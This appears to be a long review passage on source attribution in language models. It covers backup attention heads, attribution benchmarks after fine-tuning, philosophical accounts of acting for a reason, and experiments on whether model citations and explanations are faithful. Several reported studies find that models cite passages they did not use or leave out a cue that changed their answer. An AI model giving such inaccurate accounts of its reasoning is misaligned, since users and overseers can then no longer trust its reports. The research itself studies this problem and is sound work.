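Some components of language models take over when others are switched off. The best-known case involves attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this prediction to three main heads that copy the name to the output. Switching off all three lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads, named "backup name mover heads" in the paper, compensated.

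Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in more detail. The correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57 on average, and by 2.29 after they switched off the three main heads. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they switched off the main heads again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the normal run, the gap between the logits fell by another 0.57, so the total drop was 0.85 instead of 0.28.

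This experiment follows AC2 because it removes a possible cause while holding the backup at its actual value. The main heads matter about three times as much as simple removal suggests. But they are not an actual cause of the model choosing "Mary" in Halpern's strict sense, at least on average, because "Mary" still leads by a margin of about 1.72.

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and warns that testing components one at a time will systematically miss such causes. Mueller says that removing the main component reveals that component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, as it is in GPT-2. If the backup were perfect, removing the main component would not change the output, so the test would miss the main component too.

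Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if we examine both only in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, with and without the main heads present, and look for effects that grow when the main heads are gone. They judged the resulting ranking with a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their method scored 0.94 at finding the known backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth in the removal effect was positively correlated with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

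The same two-stage test works for documents. Removing B has no effect on either program while A is present, but once A is gone, removing B makes both lose the answer. The test therefore shows that B can substitute for A, but not whether a program read B while A was there.

### Was the backup really inactive?

Preemption requires a backup that was kept from acting. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the supposed backups were active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they changed it in steps and measured how other components responded. They write λ for the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement:

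contribution of a component = a constant + γ × λ

The components' contributions changed along nearly straight lines as the main signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component pushed harder toward the correct verdict as the signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma 2 went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9. Ahmad and colleagues compare such components to counterweights, because removing the main signal releases a force that was already there.

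They also tested the GPT-2 heads, and seven of the ten they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads already contributed 0.57 with nothing removed, and contributed more as more of the main heads were switched off. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads one by one from another small model, Pythia-410M, increased the backup response and reduced the activity of heads that suppress copying.

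These backup heads are therefore probably not completely dormant in the normal run. But most of the evidence for a fixed counterweight comes from one true-or-false task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not follow the rule. For attribution, this mainly means that classifying components as "used" or "not used" may be too simple. A component can contribute a little in the normal run and much more after a removal, so its effect after the removal overstates what it did before.

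These experiments also concern components rather than sources. The main heads and the backup heads copy the same name from the same prompt, so deleting "Mary" would leave both with nothing to copy. The experiments show that a model can have several routes from a source to an output, but not that one document can preempt another. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Several components often contribute to the same result, but their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference.

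### When the backup is in the weights

The most common backup for a document is what the model learned in training. If the model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting a document that says so has almost no effect, whether the model copied the answer (the sequential reader), recalled it from memory (the same program with the order reversed) or combined the two (the joint reader). This backup is harder to study than document B because no change to the prompt can remove it.

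Trinh and colleagues instead added knowledge to the weights through fine-tuning. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from withheld texts. To select these passages, GPT-4o rated ten candidates from each collection for relevance. It then joined the six passages into one continuous document while keeping track of where each came from.

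The fine-tuning raised the share of questions answered correctly without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. The third model was Qwen3 32B.

They tested four attribution methods. ContextCite and AttriBoT rely on changes in the response's probability. TracLLM does too, but it repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts that score best. A part's score depends on both the effect of removing it and how much it helps when it is the only text supplied. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal states for the response with those for the context.

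Four metrics measure how well these methods perform:

- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) measures whether the k highest-ranked passages are sufficient and necessary for correct answers before fine-tuning.
- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures how similar the rankings are before and after fine-tuning, with most of the weight on the top ranks.
- The attribution preservation score (APS) combines BCS and CAC.
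- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as already learned or new. It covers only questions that the model learned to answer without passages through fine-tuning.

BCS has two parts. Let G be the gain in accuracy from supplying all six passages instead of none:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / G

removal impact = (accuracy with all six − accuracy without the top k) / G

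BCS = √(utility × removal impact)

APS = 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC)

The table gives the results for the top three passages. Each cell lists Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B in that order.

| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56, 0.49, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.39, 0.56 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43, 0.42, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.38, 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 |
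| TokenShapley | 0.13, 0.53, 0.45 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.46 | 0.20, 0.47, 0.45 |

The best SSP was only 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The two parts of BCS show how well passages can replace one another. For Qwen3 32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the gain from the full context on its own. Removing it lost only 7% of the gain, because the other five passages could largely make up for it. The model had not yet been fine-tuned, so the information that compensated for the missing passage was mostly in the prompt. This example shows that passages can be redundant in a real language model, but it doesn't establish whether the model read them jointly or relied on one.

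Redundant passages also help explain the low SSP. The researchers turned AttriBoT and TokenShapley scores into labels by calling a passage new if it had at least an equal share of the total score, and already learned otherwise. They reasoned that if a relevant passage has little effect, the model must already know something it contains. But the other five passages are also relevant, so removing one may have little effect because another contains the same information.

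### Should the score stay the same?

Trinh and colleagues explicitly base CAC on the assumption that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model also knows the fact, so its attribution should not change. They therefore treat a low CAC as a sign that a method's scores follow the model's knowledge instead of the passage's contribution.

Anyone who defines attribution as dependence should reject this assumption. Suppose a model given the passage answers correctly with probability 0.97, both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the probability without the passage is 0.05, so the passage's removal effect is 0.92. After fine-tuning, the model has the fact stored in its weights, the probability without the passage is 0.95, and the removal effect is 0.02. The answer has become less dependent on the passage, so a score that stayed at 0.92 would be wrong.

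The assumption also fails for reliance, unless we know that the model still gets its answer from the passage. A faithful score has to fall if fine-tuning leads the model to answer from memory, but should stay the same if the model keeps copying from the passage. CAC penalizes a change in ranking in both cases.

Only support is certain to stay the same, because what a passage says doesn't depend on what a model knows. But a method can measure support without examining the model. For example, ranking passages by their similarity to the question would give the same order before and after fine-tuning, and so the highest possible CAC. It would need a BCS of only about 0.32 to match the best APS in the table.

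The low CAC values may also be partly due to noise. The metric compares the top passage in both rankings, then the top two, then the top three, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.31 on average, and AttriBoT and TracLLM scored only 0.34 to 0.36 on the two smaller models. If several passages are almost equally useful, small changes in their scores can reorder them. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated texts would show how much of the reordering has nothing to do with the facts it learned.

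Trinh and colleagues rightly warn that a system that discards low-scoring passages can throw away evidence. In their example, a user asks about a programming command that works only in certain versions of a software library. The documentation confirms the answer, but the passage gets a low score because the model can answer without it. Such a system should check whether each passage supports the answer before discarding it, because the user needs that evidence even when the model can answer without it.

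## What further evidence would show that a source was the reason?

People often have several good reasons to do something but act on only one of them. Blake-Turner (2022), in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, describes someone who brings an umbrella on a rainy day because it complements their outfit. The rain is a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favor of bringing the umbrella, but the outfit is the motivating reason, the one the person acts on.

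A document that states the answer to a question supports that answer whether or not the model used it. Removing the document may show that it affected the output, but a document can affect the output without being the reason for it. For example, an article about the German parliament can lead a model to recall Germany's capital from its training.

### Why a reason has to be a cause

Until 1963, most philosophers denied that the reasons for which people act cause their actions. Donald Davidson changed the prevailing view by pointing out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. He wrote that a reason explains an action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason" (quoted in Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). He saw no real alternative to reading this "because" as causal.

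The same argument applies when two documents state the answer. They support it equally well, so we have to find out which one helped produce it.

Davidson's argument makes causation necessary for acting on a reason, but it doesn't make it sufficient.

### The right cause by the wrong route

Davidson himself described the problem with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip, and they caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go for that reason, or for any reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

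In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong before he acts, but it can also go wrong afterward. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses a gunman who shoots at a victim and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally and got the result he wanted, but not in the way he intended.

Something similar could happen with a document. Suppose an article gives its publisher's address in Berlin at the top and states in its fifth paragraph that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Asked for Germany's capital, a model that repeats the first city it finds would answer "Berlin". The article was in the prompt, supports the answer, and caused it, so it seems to meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' requirements for a faithful citation, even though its statement about the capital did not affect the answer.

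Davidson thought that no one could specify the right route, and Keil defends his pessimism. Keil compares deviant chains to a medicine's side effects, which differ from its other effects only in being unwanted. Similarly, nothing in the physics of the climber's hand marks the process as deviant. Deviating from the person's plan doesn't set the chain apart either, since every course of events deviates slightly from what people plan.

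This pessimism is less worrying for documents, because a user can specify which differences matter. Someone who maintains the article wants the answer to change if the article's statement about the capital changes, and to stay the same if the publisher moves to Hamburg. That rules out the publisher's address as a route, though it doesn't define the right route for every case.

### What it takes for a belief to rest on evidence

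Epistemologists have the same problem with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys attempts to define the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a person suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. The belief that Sylvia is there helped cause the belief about the leg, but it isn't the evidence on which the person bases that belief.

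Kevin McCain solves this by counting only direct causes, so the belief about the leg rests on the pain alone. But then a conclusion reached in two steps no longer rests on the premises of the first. This would be awkward for language models, because a document affects the output only through many intermediate computations. Ru Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief because the person thinks the reason supports it. John Turri requires that the reason's causing the belief manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern.

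*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason. Blake-Turner also mentions the disposition to stop relying on a reason after learning that it doesn't support the conclusion. Dispositions are relatively easy to test in a language model, since we can edit the prompt and run the model again. But someone who loses one of two good reasons for a belief may not revise it, so the simple dispositional account has the same trouble with duplicate documents as the but-for test.

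Epistemologists also disagree about backup reasons. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that a client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence, but its emotional force alone would be too weak to produce the belief. Marshall Swain's theory counts the argument as a basis for the belief, because in suitable circumstances it would have caused the belief if the cards had not. Alvin Goldman denies that the lawyer's belief is justified if only the cards produced it. By Swain's standard, a model that copies its answer from document A might also base it on an unused document B. Goldman's view is more useful for attribution, since a faithful attribution concerns what actually produced the answer.

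Some philosophers might object that a language model can't have reasons at all. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models systematically lack proper basing, because they sometimes act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly without being able to fix it. This shows that a model's explanations and actions don't always match, but not that its actions have no basis, since people can also act for a reason and misreport it.

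A narrower notion of a reason is enough for attribution, and it doesn't require the model to have beliefs or desires. A source is the reason for an output if what the source states led to the output because that content bears on the question.

### Why this answer and not another?

An explanation usually tells us why one thing happened rather than another, even if nobody mentions the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, gives the example of Elizabeth opening a door. We could ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael doing so. A stuffy room might explain why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of Michael.

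The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for answering such questions, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) develops for AI. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose a user asks when a footbridge opened, and the prompt contains this invented sentence:

*The Marlow Street footbridge opened in 1931, two years after work began in 1929.*

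The model answers "1931". If it took that date from the sentence, the opening date stated there explains why it answered "1931" rather than "1934", because nothing in the prompt gave 1934 as the opening date. If it had learned the date in training but would have declined to answer without a document, the sentence explains only why it answered at all.

Lipton's rule also suggests the experiment of changing the date in the sentence to 1934, which would supply the missing counterpart. He added that the two cases should have largely similar histories to make the difference stand out, so the edit should change nothing else. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates the rule into formal logic. It argues that citing differences may not be enough, and adds conditions on how the two cases resemble and differ.

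### Four tests for a document

**Change the relevant fact.** If the document is the reason for the answer, the answer should follow the change. We can measure this on the log-odds scale:

content effect = log[p(1931) / p(1934)] with the original − log[p(1931) / p(1934)] with the edited text

Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 and "1934" a probability of 0.01 with the original text, and 0.02 and 0.88 with the edited text. The content effect is then 8.28. If the probabilities with the edited text are 0.85 and 0.05 instead, the effect is 1.67. The document still has some influence, but the model mostly keeps its old answer.

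Another test is to change the wording but keep the facts, in which case the answer should stay the same. A good rewording targets a particular shortcut. For example, a model that prints the first year in the document would pass the previous test, but it would answer "1929" if the sentence mentioned the start of work first. The comparison has to include the answer the shortcut would give, because we could miss the switch to 1929 if we measured only the odds of 1931 against 1934.

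**The source should affect the answer through its content.** To test this, researchers can find an internal state that represents the opening date, whatever words express it, and replace it with the state from a run in which the date was 1934. The answer should change even though the prompt doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* discusses the related question of how a person's mental properties, as opposed to physical ones, can make a difference to what they do.

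**Correctly predicting the result of an untried edit would be further evidence.** Many explanations can fit known results, so a claim about the reason should also predict the result of a new edit, and the researcher should write that prediction down before running the model. For instance, we could edit the document to say that the bridge opened four years after work began in 1929. If the model uses the document, it should answer "1933", although that year doesn't appear in the text.

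The table applies these tests to three models. One reads the document, one prints the first year it finds, and one has memorized that the bridge opened in 1931 but answers only if the prompt contains a document. For the last model, the document is only an enabling condition.

| Test | Reads the document | Prints the first year | Needs a document to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
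| Document removed | declines | declines | declines |
| Opening date changed to 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1931 |
| Same facts, with 1929 first | 1931 | 1929 | 1931 |
| Internal state for the opening date set to 1934 | 1934 | has no such state | 1931 |
| "Four years after work began in 1929" | 1933 | 1929 | 1931 |

The changed date exposes only the model that answers from memory, and the rewording exposes only the one that prints the first year, so it takes both edits to distinguish all three models. Removing the document doesn't distinguish any of them.

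However, a model can fail such a test even if it relied on the document. For example, it might be unable to add four years to 1929. We could also add a note that the date is a misprint, which should make a careful reader hesitate. A model that ignores the note may still rely on the document but accept its date too readily.

We also can't replace the edits by asking the model which evidence is good. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) used 500 constructed scenarios that separately varied features such as a source's track record, the quality of its evidence and the order of presentation. The cues that the models could identify often differed from the cues that influenced their judgments. The paper tested only three Qwen models.

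### A standard for internal evidence

The internal test is the hardest to carry out, because several kinds of result can be mistaken for evidence that a model used something. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, examined this problem with a cause whose effect on the answer was already known. The experiments tested whether a model uses that cause when it later explains its answer. Whether the answer depended on the cause is a different question, but the same standard of evidence applies to both.

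The material was a set of 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each one, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The effect of this cue was:

flip rate = P(answer = X | cue naming X) − P(answer = X | no cue)

It was 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. Without the cue, the models chose the same wrong option about 22% of the time. Confusion alone would have spread the errors over all the wrong options, so the cue did more than confuse the models. Yet when asked why they had chosen X, they attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations.

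An explanation may leave out the cue because the model didn't use it when writing the explanation, or because the model used it without mentioning it. To distinguish these cases, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and compared a cue naming X with one naming another wrong option. The main measure, Δ, is based on the model's next-token probabilities just before the explanation starts. A Δ of 1 means that an internal edit shifted these probabilities as far toward those produced by the other cue as changing the cue itself would.

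An edit can have an effect for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the standard subtracts the effect of a control:

specificity = Δ(edit based on the cue) − Δ(control edit)

The control edit uses the same procedure at the same place in the model, but carries no information about which option the cue named. It serves the same purpose for the model's internal states as a placebo edit does for the prompt. No control can match the original edit in every respect, so the standard also requires researchers to check and report any remaining differences, such as the size of the edits.

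### Three promising results that failed

A few components seemed to carry the cue's effect on one set of questions, where the 24 top-ranked components accounted for 2.42 times as much of that effect as random components of the same type in the same layers. But some components matter for any fluent text, so a few will always stand out. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its spread, both below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set.

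**There was no clear evidence that internal states carried the cue into the explanation.** Copying states from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained gave a Δ of 0.194. States from a run with a different cue gave 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on which option the cue named. Most of the effect came from copying states into the wrong positions. After the positions were corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The test used only 40 questions and the smallest Qwen model, and it could not rule out an effect of a few percent.

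**The model's internal states showed which option the cue named.** Eftekharizadeh estimated how each named option shifts the model's internal state, and used the difference between two options' shifts as a direction. These directions predicted the shifts on new questions with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The next step was to erase the part of the state along the direction and see whether the explanation changed.

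The largest effect occurred in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing gave a Δ of 0.0028. This was more than the effect of a random direction with the same statistical shape as the model's typical states. For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels in the fitting data and fitted new directions the same way. These directions contained no information about the cue, but they reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule set in advance required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval.

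Despite this failure, something related to the cue may remain. The specificity was still positive, at 0.0007 to 0.0011, and its interval excluded zero in two of three repetitions. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so the control wasn't a perfect match. But the whole effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so even a clear pass would have revealed very little of any route from the cue to the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing had no detectable effect. Qwen3-8B showed a detectable effect when Eftekharizadeh replaced the state instead of erasing it, but that effect was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

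*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a similar gap between what can be read from a model and what controls its output. It identified a stable internal direction that matched the answer supported by the prompt, even when the model's yes-or-no answer did not. The direction held up against random and sham controls, but it could not be used to flip the answer. Similarly, the accuracy of the probe by Brink and colleagues shows that a model's activations contain information about where a name came from, but not that the model uses this information.

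### The one result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same tests on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the state along the cue's direction with its value under the other cue gave a Δ of 0.00047. The scrambled directions gave 16% to 23% of that Δ, and the random ones 1% to 4%, so the result met the standard in all three repetitions.

One of two other possible explanations is that the edits differed in size. The cue's edit was about three times as large as the scrambled edit and twelve times as large as the random one, because directions of equal length can change a state by different amounts. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, which could be enough to fail the test. Eftekharizadeh reported the imbalance but did not adjust the result for it.

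The other possible explanation is that the model responded to the expert's disagreement with its answer instead of to the particular option. The model's answer stayed fixed at X, so changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the same problem affects the other three models.

The smaller model's results are also a good reason not to assume that a model uses whatever can be read from its internal states. The cue raised this model's rate of choosing the named option by only 29.7 percentage points, less than half the increase for Llama-3.2-3B. But the named option was almost as easy to read from its internal states, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95.

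### Why a failed control doesn't show that a source was unused

A failed control means only that one edit, at one place and strength, didn't produce good evidence of use. The model could still have used the cue through another direction, through a pattern spread over several positions, or in a form that survives removing a single direction. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports "not established" instead of "not used".

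This caution is especially important because Eftekharizadeh picked the layer where the named option was easiest to read, which was the second or third. Information about words in the prompt is usually easiest to read in early layers, but the model may use it in much later ones. Picking the layer where an edit has the largest effect would create the opposite problem, because a search over many layers can find a large effect by chance.

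For the same reason, three failures don't prove absence, but they show that anyone who relied on one of the original results would have claimed too much.

### Is behavior enough?

On one view, a source is the reason for an answer if the answer responds to the source's content in the right way. The dispositional account of basing supports this view, since it defines a belief's basis by what would lead someone to revise the belief. We also judge people's reasons mostly by what they do and would do, without examining their brains. A company can learn from its chatbot's behavior whether the answers will follow a corrected refund policy.

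Eftekharizadeh's experiments also show how much clearer behavioral evidence can be than internal evidence. A simple comparison established that the cue changed the answers by more than 60 points. Much more elaborate internal tests addressed a different question and gave no firm answer, because the effects they found were tiny or hard to interpret.

However, a disposition can exist without operating on a given occasion. Blake-Turner retells Ernest Sosa's example of a fragile vase that falls and shatters because a demon zaps it at the moment of impact, not because it is fragile. Similarly, a model might follow a document whenever the document contradicts its memory, and answer from memory whenever the two agree. Every change to the relevant fact creates a contradiction, so the model would pass the test each time, even though it would have answered from memory on the original prompt, where document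 and memory agree.

This makes no practical difference to the company with the refund policy, because the answer will change to match any correction. But it does matter to someone who asks where a particular past answer came from.

### Does the internal route have to be shown?

A second position is that claims about reasons are claims about the route from the source to the output, so only evidence about that route can establish them. Deviant chains are the best argument for this, because they have the same cause and result as the normal case and differ only in how the two are connected. Internal edits also have a practical advantage, since they leave the prompt unchanged and so don't create a contradiction between the document and the model's memory or between two documents.

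But an internal edit shows only what the model does in an altered state, and backup components may respond to the alteration. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which internal states represent the document's content. If we demanded a complete account of the route from source to output, we could hardly ever call a source the reason.

It is more reasonable to ask for evidence that excludes the specific wrong ways of reaching the answer that matter in a given case. In the footbridge example, these are printing the first year and answering from memory. Editing the prompt can exclude the first. Memory is harder to exclude because a model may use it only when it agrees with the document, so internal evidence is most needed there.

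### Could training make the question answerable?

A third position is that developers should build models whose reasons we can check, instead of trying to reconstruct the reasons of models that weren't designed for this. An ordinary model may combine a document with its memory in a way that no short attribution accurately describes. A developer can avoid this by restricting the route from the document to the output. In the pairs of models that DeYoung and colleagues describe, the second model sees only what the first selects, so we could edit the selected passage and see what the second model does. Steerling-8B, which builds its output from labeled concepts, follows the same general approach.

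Developers could also use the content tests in training. They could give a model many documents with altered facts and reward it both for following those facts and for giving the same answer when the same facts are worded differently. Some results suggest that models are flexible enough in how they use evidence for this to work. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, changing how prompts presented the evidence, or adding rules for weighing it, changed which cues influenced the models' decisions. The models still did well on factual questions when the prompt stated the truth explicitly. But these were changes to prompts, so they don't show that training would have a lasting effect.

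This approach doesn't help with models already in use, and restricting the route may make a model less capable. For instance, a model that writes from a single selected passage can't easily combine ten documents. It may also fill gaps in the passage with what it learned in training, so the restriction doesn't rule out the weights as a source.

Training on a test can also make the test less informative. A model rewarded for following altered dates may learn to recognize altered dates and treat ordinary documents differently. Developers would therefore have to reserve some kinds of edit for evaluation. If a model trained on changed dates and names also follows changed quantities, negations and implied facts, it is more likely to have learned to answer from the documents.

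## Do the citations and explanations that models write meet these criteria?

A model can state its sources with a bracketed number, a closing line that names what it relied on, or a few sentences of explanation. Researchers test these statements by changing the prompt or the model's internal states and observing the effect on the answer and the stated source. The conclusions they can draw depend on the change they make.

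| What the researchers do | What this can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copy words of the answer into another document | Whether a small addition moves the citation | Whether the model used the document it first cited |
| Change a fact in all the documents | Whether the answer follows the documents | Which document it follows, and what happens when documents and memory agree |
| Replace internal states | How the model decides to cite | Where the answer came from |
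| Remove a suggestion | Whether the answer depends on it | What the model used if something else could replace it |
| Insert a word or change a concept | Whether explanations mention what affects the answer | Whether they describe its role correctly |
| Predict the answer to a changed prompt | Whether the written reasoning is informative about behavior | Whether the model reached its answer that way |

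### Copying a few words into another document

Wallat and colleagues tested their condition that irrelevant additions should not change a citation, using Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to cite documents. They used real search queries, each with five Wikipedia passages:

1. The model answers a question and attaches citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin".
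2. The researchers copy one of these phrases to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in the prompt, and the researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

The phrases averaged two to four tokens, so most of them stated no fact on their own. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conjectured that post-rationalization is common.

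Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

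### The control without planted words

A model might have cited the altered document even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

effect of planting = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

The table shows the results for Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used.

| Where the words went | Words planted | No words planted | Effect in points |
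|---|---|---|---|
| A passage the answer didn't cite | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 |
| A passage taken from another question | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 |
| A passage cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| The same, counting only citations for the tested sentence | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 |

The control rate in the first row has to be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks the most likely token here, it repeats its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan selected the passage because that answer did not cite it.

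The third row includes only passages that the model already cited somewhere in its answer, so the control rate is 100%. After planting, the model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, so planting made it cite them less often. Without the control, these rates would look like widespread post-rationalization.

In the main test, where the words were planted in an uncited passage, the effect was 14.8 points on HAGRID, a second Wikipedia-based dataset. About one citation in seven on the first two datasets therefore followed the planted words. The effect was 9.1 points on a third Wikipedia-based dataset and only 2.9 points on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages.

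### Why the two studies' rates differ

The two studies' rates for unrelated passages are fairly close, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions. Their rates for relevant passages that the model had not cited differ sharply, at 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues included only answers that repeated the original phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Over all cases, Wallat and colleagues' 57% would be roughly 36% to 40%, still more than twice the rate for Qwen.

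The citation format probably explains more. Command R+ can attach several documents to one phrase, so it can cite the altered document and keep its original citation. Qwen had to drop the original citation to add a new one. The planted text also differed. Wallat and colleagues copied the exact phrase that had the citation, while Khan and Bhuyan copied part of a sentence.

Command R+ also follows an unusual procedure. It predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes an answer with citations. Wallat and colleagues chose documents that had passed the relevance step, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

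The missing control is less likely to explain the 57%. The model did not cite those documents when they lacked the planted phrase, so the control rate should be close to zero unless the model's citations vary between runs.

### How to read a citation that moves

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for a moved citation. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. If the planted words include the answer, the prompt contains the answer twice, and a model that reads both passages could reasonably cite either.

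A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could recall every answer from memory and always cite the passage that best matches it. Four stray words might never change which passage that is, so the model would pass the test without using any document. "One in seven" therefore doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful, but it does show that a model's choice of citation can depend on a few matching words, even when another passage supports the answer much better.

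Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training for correct answers improves citations. They compared Qwen with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The agents' rates differed from Qwen's by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and the only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 points for one agent on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The results may not hold for agents that search for themselves, because these agents had learned to run their own searches but were given fixed passages here, and one declined to answer up to 52% of the questions.

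### Changing the fact itself

Wallat and colleagues' other condition is that changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the answer or the way the model reaches it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether the answer changes. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. The model used the passages if it then gives the false value, and answered from memory if it gives the original.

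The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation. The cited passage could not support the answer, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage.

The rates depend on how implausible the new date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the edit moved the date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it moved the date by 18 to 40 years and 16.3% when it moved the date by 120 to 200 years. We therefore can't infer how often the model answers from memory when the passages are correct, because they then don't conflict with its memory. Larger models may also detect the edit. About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both the false date and the date from memory, with a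 note that the source seemed wrong.

Changing every passage at once avoids the problem of duplicates, since no passage still contains the original date. But the test then can't show which passage the model used.

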